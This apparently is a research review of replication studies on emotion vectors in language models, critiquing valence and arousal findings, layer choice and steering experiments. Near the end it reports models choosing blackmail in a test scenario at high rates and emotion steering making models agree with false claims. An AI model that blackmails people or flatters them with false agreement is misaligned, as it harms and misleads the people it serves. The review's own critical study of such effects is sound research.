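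Some of Hong's pass thresholds were also easy to reach. One check required at least five of the 171 vectors to correlate with the model's preferences at 0.3 or more. With 64 activities, chance would produce about three such correlations on average, and often many more because the vectors are so similar. Hong found 139, so the lenient threshold did not affect the result.

Readers cannot work out from the post how many tests the seven-model programme involved. Human ratings contain some error, so a correlation of 0.998 would be surprising over a long list of emotions, but much easier to reach with a short list of strongly pleasant and unpleasant ones. The post describes one model's figures as maximums, which suggests that the author also selected the best layer or step.

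### What the studies share

Most of the studies took their emotion words from Anthropic's list, and most copied its method. *Gemotions* cites rain1955's repository as its "initial 20-emotion proof of concept", although rain1955's card describes only nine emotions. The two studies may therefore be stages of one project, and the different counts could mean there was another run.

The stories are more varied, since at least five models wrote them. Van der Ben and colleagues ran each of their two models on both sets of stories, and the best valence correlation was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations. The valence result therefore doesn't depend on using stories from one particular model, or on running a model on stories it wrote.

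The shared recipe forces some pairs of emotion vectors to point in opposing directions, whatever the model represents. It subtracts the average over all emotions, so the vectors sum to zero. If n vectors have equal length and sum to zero, the average cosine similarity between two of them is −1/(n − 1), which is −0.125 for nine emotions. The right baseline for the value of −0.61 for "happy" and "desperate" on rain1955's card is therefore −0.125 rather than zero, and −0.61 is still well below it.

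The choice of baseline helps explain why Jeong's nine-model study found no model in which "happy" and "sad" had a negative similarity, which Jeong presented as a failure of Anthropic's method. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text rather than the average over emotions, so every vector includes whatever distinguishes emotional from neutral text, which makes the vectors more alike. The seven-model programme had a similar problem. With a neutral baseline, the vectors' correlation with the valence of ordinary text was −0.05. When the author compared each emotion with the other emotions instead, it rose to 0.51. If both figures come from the same 60 texts, the author chose the method on the test data, and the 0.51 needs checking on new texts.

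In Jeong's twelve-model study, models from five families read the same passages, and their similarities between emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92. When Jeong varied eight settings on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, such as the number of stories and the layer, the agreement fell to 0.02–0.03. High agreement between models therefore comes partly from giving them the same texts and pipeline.

### The warning from candidate genes

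In genetics, many small studies supported a hypothesis that later failed. From the 1990s, researchers tested genes that seemed biologically relevant to depression, usually in small samples, and many reported positive results. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues took the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each and tested them in preregistered analyses, with samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression and looked for interactions with experiences such as childhood abuse. They found no clear evidence linking any of the 18 genes to depression. As a group, the genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

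The earlier researchers could choose which variant, definition of depression and subgroup to report, so they could produce a long run of positive studies without a real effect. Genetics had already tightened its rules by the time Border's study appeared. In 2007 a working group convened by two US research institutes published criteria for replication, which required a large enough independent sample, a very similar trait and population, the same variant or one that people nearly always inherit with it, and an effect in the same direction. In 2012 the journal *Behavior Genetics* announced that it would normally publish a candidate-gene study only if it was or included a well-powered direct replication, or if it met the genome-wide threshold.

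The comparison with emotion vectors fails in two important ways. First, real variants for depression each change the odds by only a few per cent, so finding them takes huge samples, whereas a valence correlation of 0.72 over 45 emotions has a p-value below 10⁻⁷. Second, probe studies take little computing time to repeat. Hollowell's whole project used about 30 hours on a graphics processor, and rain1955's took about 30 minutes. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the valence axis, and the more serious question is whether the axis comes from the words in the stories. The comparison fits the steering results better, because some of those effects are small and one is in the wrong direction.

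### The valence axis and the words in the stories

To test the role of words, Hollowell ran an embedding-only null, looking up Gemma's input embedding for every token in the same 205,200 stories and keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. The table compares the results with those from layer 31 of 46.

| Measure | Embeddings only | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence ratings | r = 0.48 | r = 0.72 |
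| Second component and human arousal ratings | r = 0.18 | r = 0.67 |
| Share of variance in the first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

Much of the geometry can therefore be recovered from the stories' words without their order. The stories don't name their emotion, as Hollowell confirmed by hand in a sample of 300, but frightened and happy characters still do different things, which take different words to describe. The test against shuffled ratings was much easier to pass, since none of 5,000 shuffles matched the observed correlation (p ≈ 0.0002).

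The layers probably add something to valence, but Hollowell doesn't test the difference between 0.48 and 0.72. With 45 emotions, its p-value would be about 0.08 if the errors in the two correlations were independent. The errors probably tend to go in the same direction, because both correlations use the same emotions and ratings, and that would make the p-value lower. Hollowell also has ratings for 161 of the emotions from a larger word list, so repeating the comparison on those would give a clearer answer.

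A different experiment gives better evidence that the vectors reflect meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only a number in a message, such as the dose of a painkiller someone had taken. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was dangerous. Hong repeated this kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B with six messages and four emotions, and 19 of the 24 trends went in the expected direction. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the 24 trends come from only six messages.

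A vector can also order emotions correctly and still be an imprecise detector. Hollowell ran the vectors on 47,274 documents of ordinary text and found the token where each was most active. For 52.6% of the emotions, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". For random directions, the figure was 66%. The passage around an emotion vector's peak token was usually emotional.

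The claim that valence is the main axis of these vectors is well supported. The result holds across model families, story writers and lists of human ratings, and the correlations in the larger studies are far too high for layer selection to explain. The evidence for the stronger claim, that the models compute this axis rather than inherit it from word meanings, comes mainly from one model. Running the embedding null on the other models would be an easy test, since it only requires looking up vectors. If the embeddings in Apertus-8B or Gemma-4-E4B also gave correlations near 0.8, the geometry would be almost no evidence of what those models' layers do.

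### Arousal as the second axis

Arousal is much less consistent. Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 is close to the original's 0.66, but Hollowell had required an axis to be stable across emotion lists and layers, and arousal was not. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the best arousal correlations were 0.41 and 0.45 on Gemma's stories but at most 0.21 on Apertus's. *Gemotions* found that the second component separates hostile emotions from tranquil ones.

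rain1955's card does label its second component arousal, with "surprised" and "happy" at the intense end and "calm", "sad" and "guilty" at the other. The scores on a principal component sum to zero. The five scores on the card add up to −0.93, so the four missing ones must add up to +0.93, which is on the calm side. Those four are "angry", "afraid", "desperate" and "loving". Three of them are intense emotions, so the axis looks more like surprise against everything else.

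The second component is therefore not a reliable measure of arousal across models, though the models may still represent arousal in another direction. In Gemma-2-27B, arousal shows the clearest contribution from the layers, since the rise from 0.18 to 0.67 would have a p-value of about 0.004 if the errors were independent. A researcher could fit an arousal direction to half of the emotions and test it on the rest. Success in several models and on stories by different writers would greatly strengthen the case for arousal.

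### Where valence appears in the network

The studies' results differ most in how the valence correlation changes with depth. In Gemma-2-27B, the correlation is about 0.5 in the early layers and stays above 0.7 from about layer 27 until near the end. In Apertus-8B, it is near zero for the first half of the network and then rises steeply. In Gemma-4-E4B, it is between 0.68 and 0.83 at layers 13 to 16 but never exceeds 0.21 from layer 17 onward.

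rain1955 reported a valence axis at layer 28 of Gemma-4-E4B, but van der Ben and colleagues found correlations of only 0.02 and 0.10 at the same layer of the same model. Both results could be correct. rain1955's nine emotions are mostly very pleasant or very unpleasant, so valence is likely to be the largest difference between them. With 171 emotions, another difference could be larger. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the overall arrangement of the emotions barely changed where the correlation collapsed, so valence may have moved to a lower component rather than disappeared.

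The cause could also be how the activations were averaged. The original and rain1955 averaged from the 50th token, but van der Ben and colleagues describe averaging over all tokens. In many language models, the first token has very large activations, and it makes up a larger part of the average in a short story than in a long one. The first component could then partly track story length. The Apertus results are consistent with this, since the valence correlation on its own stories is 0.015 at every layer from 2 to 8, as if a single fixed feature dominated all of those layers. Repeating the analysis from the 50th token would show whether the late rise in Apertus and the collapse in Gemma are real.

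*Gemotions* reports the opposite pattern, with valence as the first component at all 11 layers tested. It supports this with the component's share of the variance, which stays between 32% and 39%. But a large share doesn't show that the component is valence. In Gemma-2-27B, the first component's share peaked at 43% in layer 10, well before its correlation with valence peaked. The *Gemotions* vectors are public, so anyone could calculate their correlations with human ratings.

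No depth profile has replicated across models so far, so a researcher can't safely choose a layer for a new model by copying the original study's two-thirds rule. The most useful check would be to fit a valence direction to half of the emotions at each layer and score it on the other half, because this doesn't depend on which component is largest.

### Steering the tone of the text

Several studies found that adding an emotion vector changes the emotion a model expresses. In Jeong's nine-model study, a separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 scenarios. Choi and Weber (2026) extracted their directions differently in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, and all three raters, who didn't know the condition, recognised the shift between joy and anger. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) found that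 three chat models expressed stronger emotion when the steering was stronger.

This claim is well supported, although steering can also damage the text. Choi and Weber's joy direction produced fluent text, while their anger direction produced mostly garbled profanity, which a classifier might score as successful steering. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how often a disturbance of that size changes the apparent emotion. Raters should also judge coherence as well as tone.

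### Steering preferences and decisions

The effects on what models choose are far less settled. Hong repeated the original's preference test, in which the model chooses between pairs of activities and each activity gets an Elo score, a rating used in chess. In Claude, adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. In Llama 3.1 8B, "content" lowered them by 4.6 points and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. The effect had the expected sign for only three of 35 emotions, and the correlation was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in the original.

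Hong concludes that the effect is strong and, apart from its sign, even more consistent than in Claude. The corresponding check passed because it ignored the sign. Under the genetic criteria, the effect is not a replication because it runs in the opposite direction. The size of the correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hong selected the 35 vectors with the strongest links to preference, so most of them probably lie along one axis from pleasant to unpleasant. If steering has a roughly proportional effect, any influence along that axis gives a correlation near 1 or −1, and the 35 vectors amount to little more than one test.

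Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, arguing that positive emotions make the model reject unsafe activities more than they make it favour helpful ones. But in Hong's smaller trial, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, the same model gave the right sign for all ten steered emotions and a correlation of 0.868. Its safety training was the same both times, so something else must have changed, such as the vectors, the steering or the scoring. Rerunning both versions with the same settings, along with random directions of the same length, would help find the cause.

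The blackmail result in *Gemotions* is too imprecise to interpret. With 100 trials per condition, the rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. All three changes are in the expected direction, and the card says the spread demonstrates causal influence. But even the largest difference, between 91% and 82%, has a p-value of about 0.06, and none of the three steered conditions differs significantly from the baseline. Detecting a true rise from 86% to 91% with 80% power would take about 640 trials per condition. A scenario with a lower baseline would be better, since a rise as large as the original study's, from 22% to 72%, would be obvious with 100 trials per condition.

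A 2026 experiment on Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B more strongly supports a different part of the original. Steering towards "happy", "loving" and "proud" made both models more likely to agree with false or dubious claims, as it had in Claude. Steering away from such emotions made answers harsher in Claude and, to some extent, in Qwen, but not in Gemma.

Emotion vectors can change some decisions in some open-weight models, but the evidence doesn't support assuming that an effect found in Claude will appear in another model, or even have the same sign. A preregistered test of the same scenarios on several new models could change this conclusion if the preregistration stated the expected direction of each effect.
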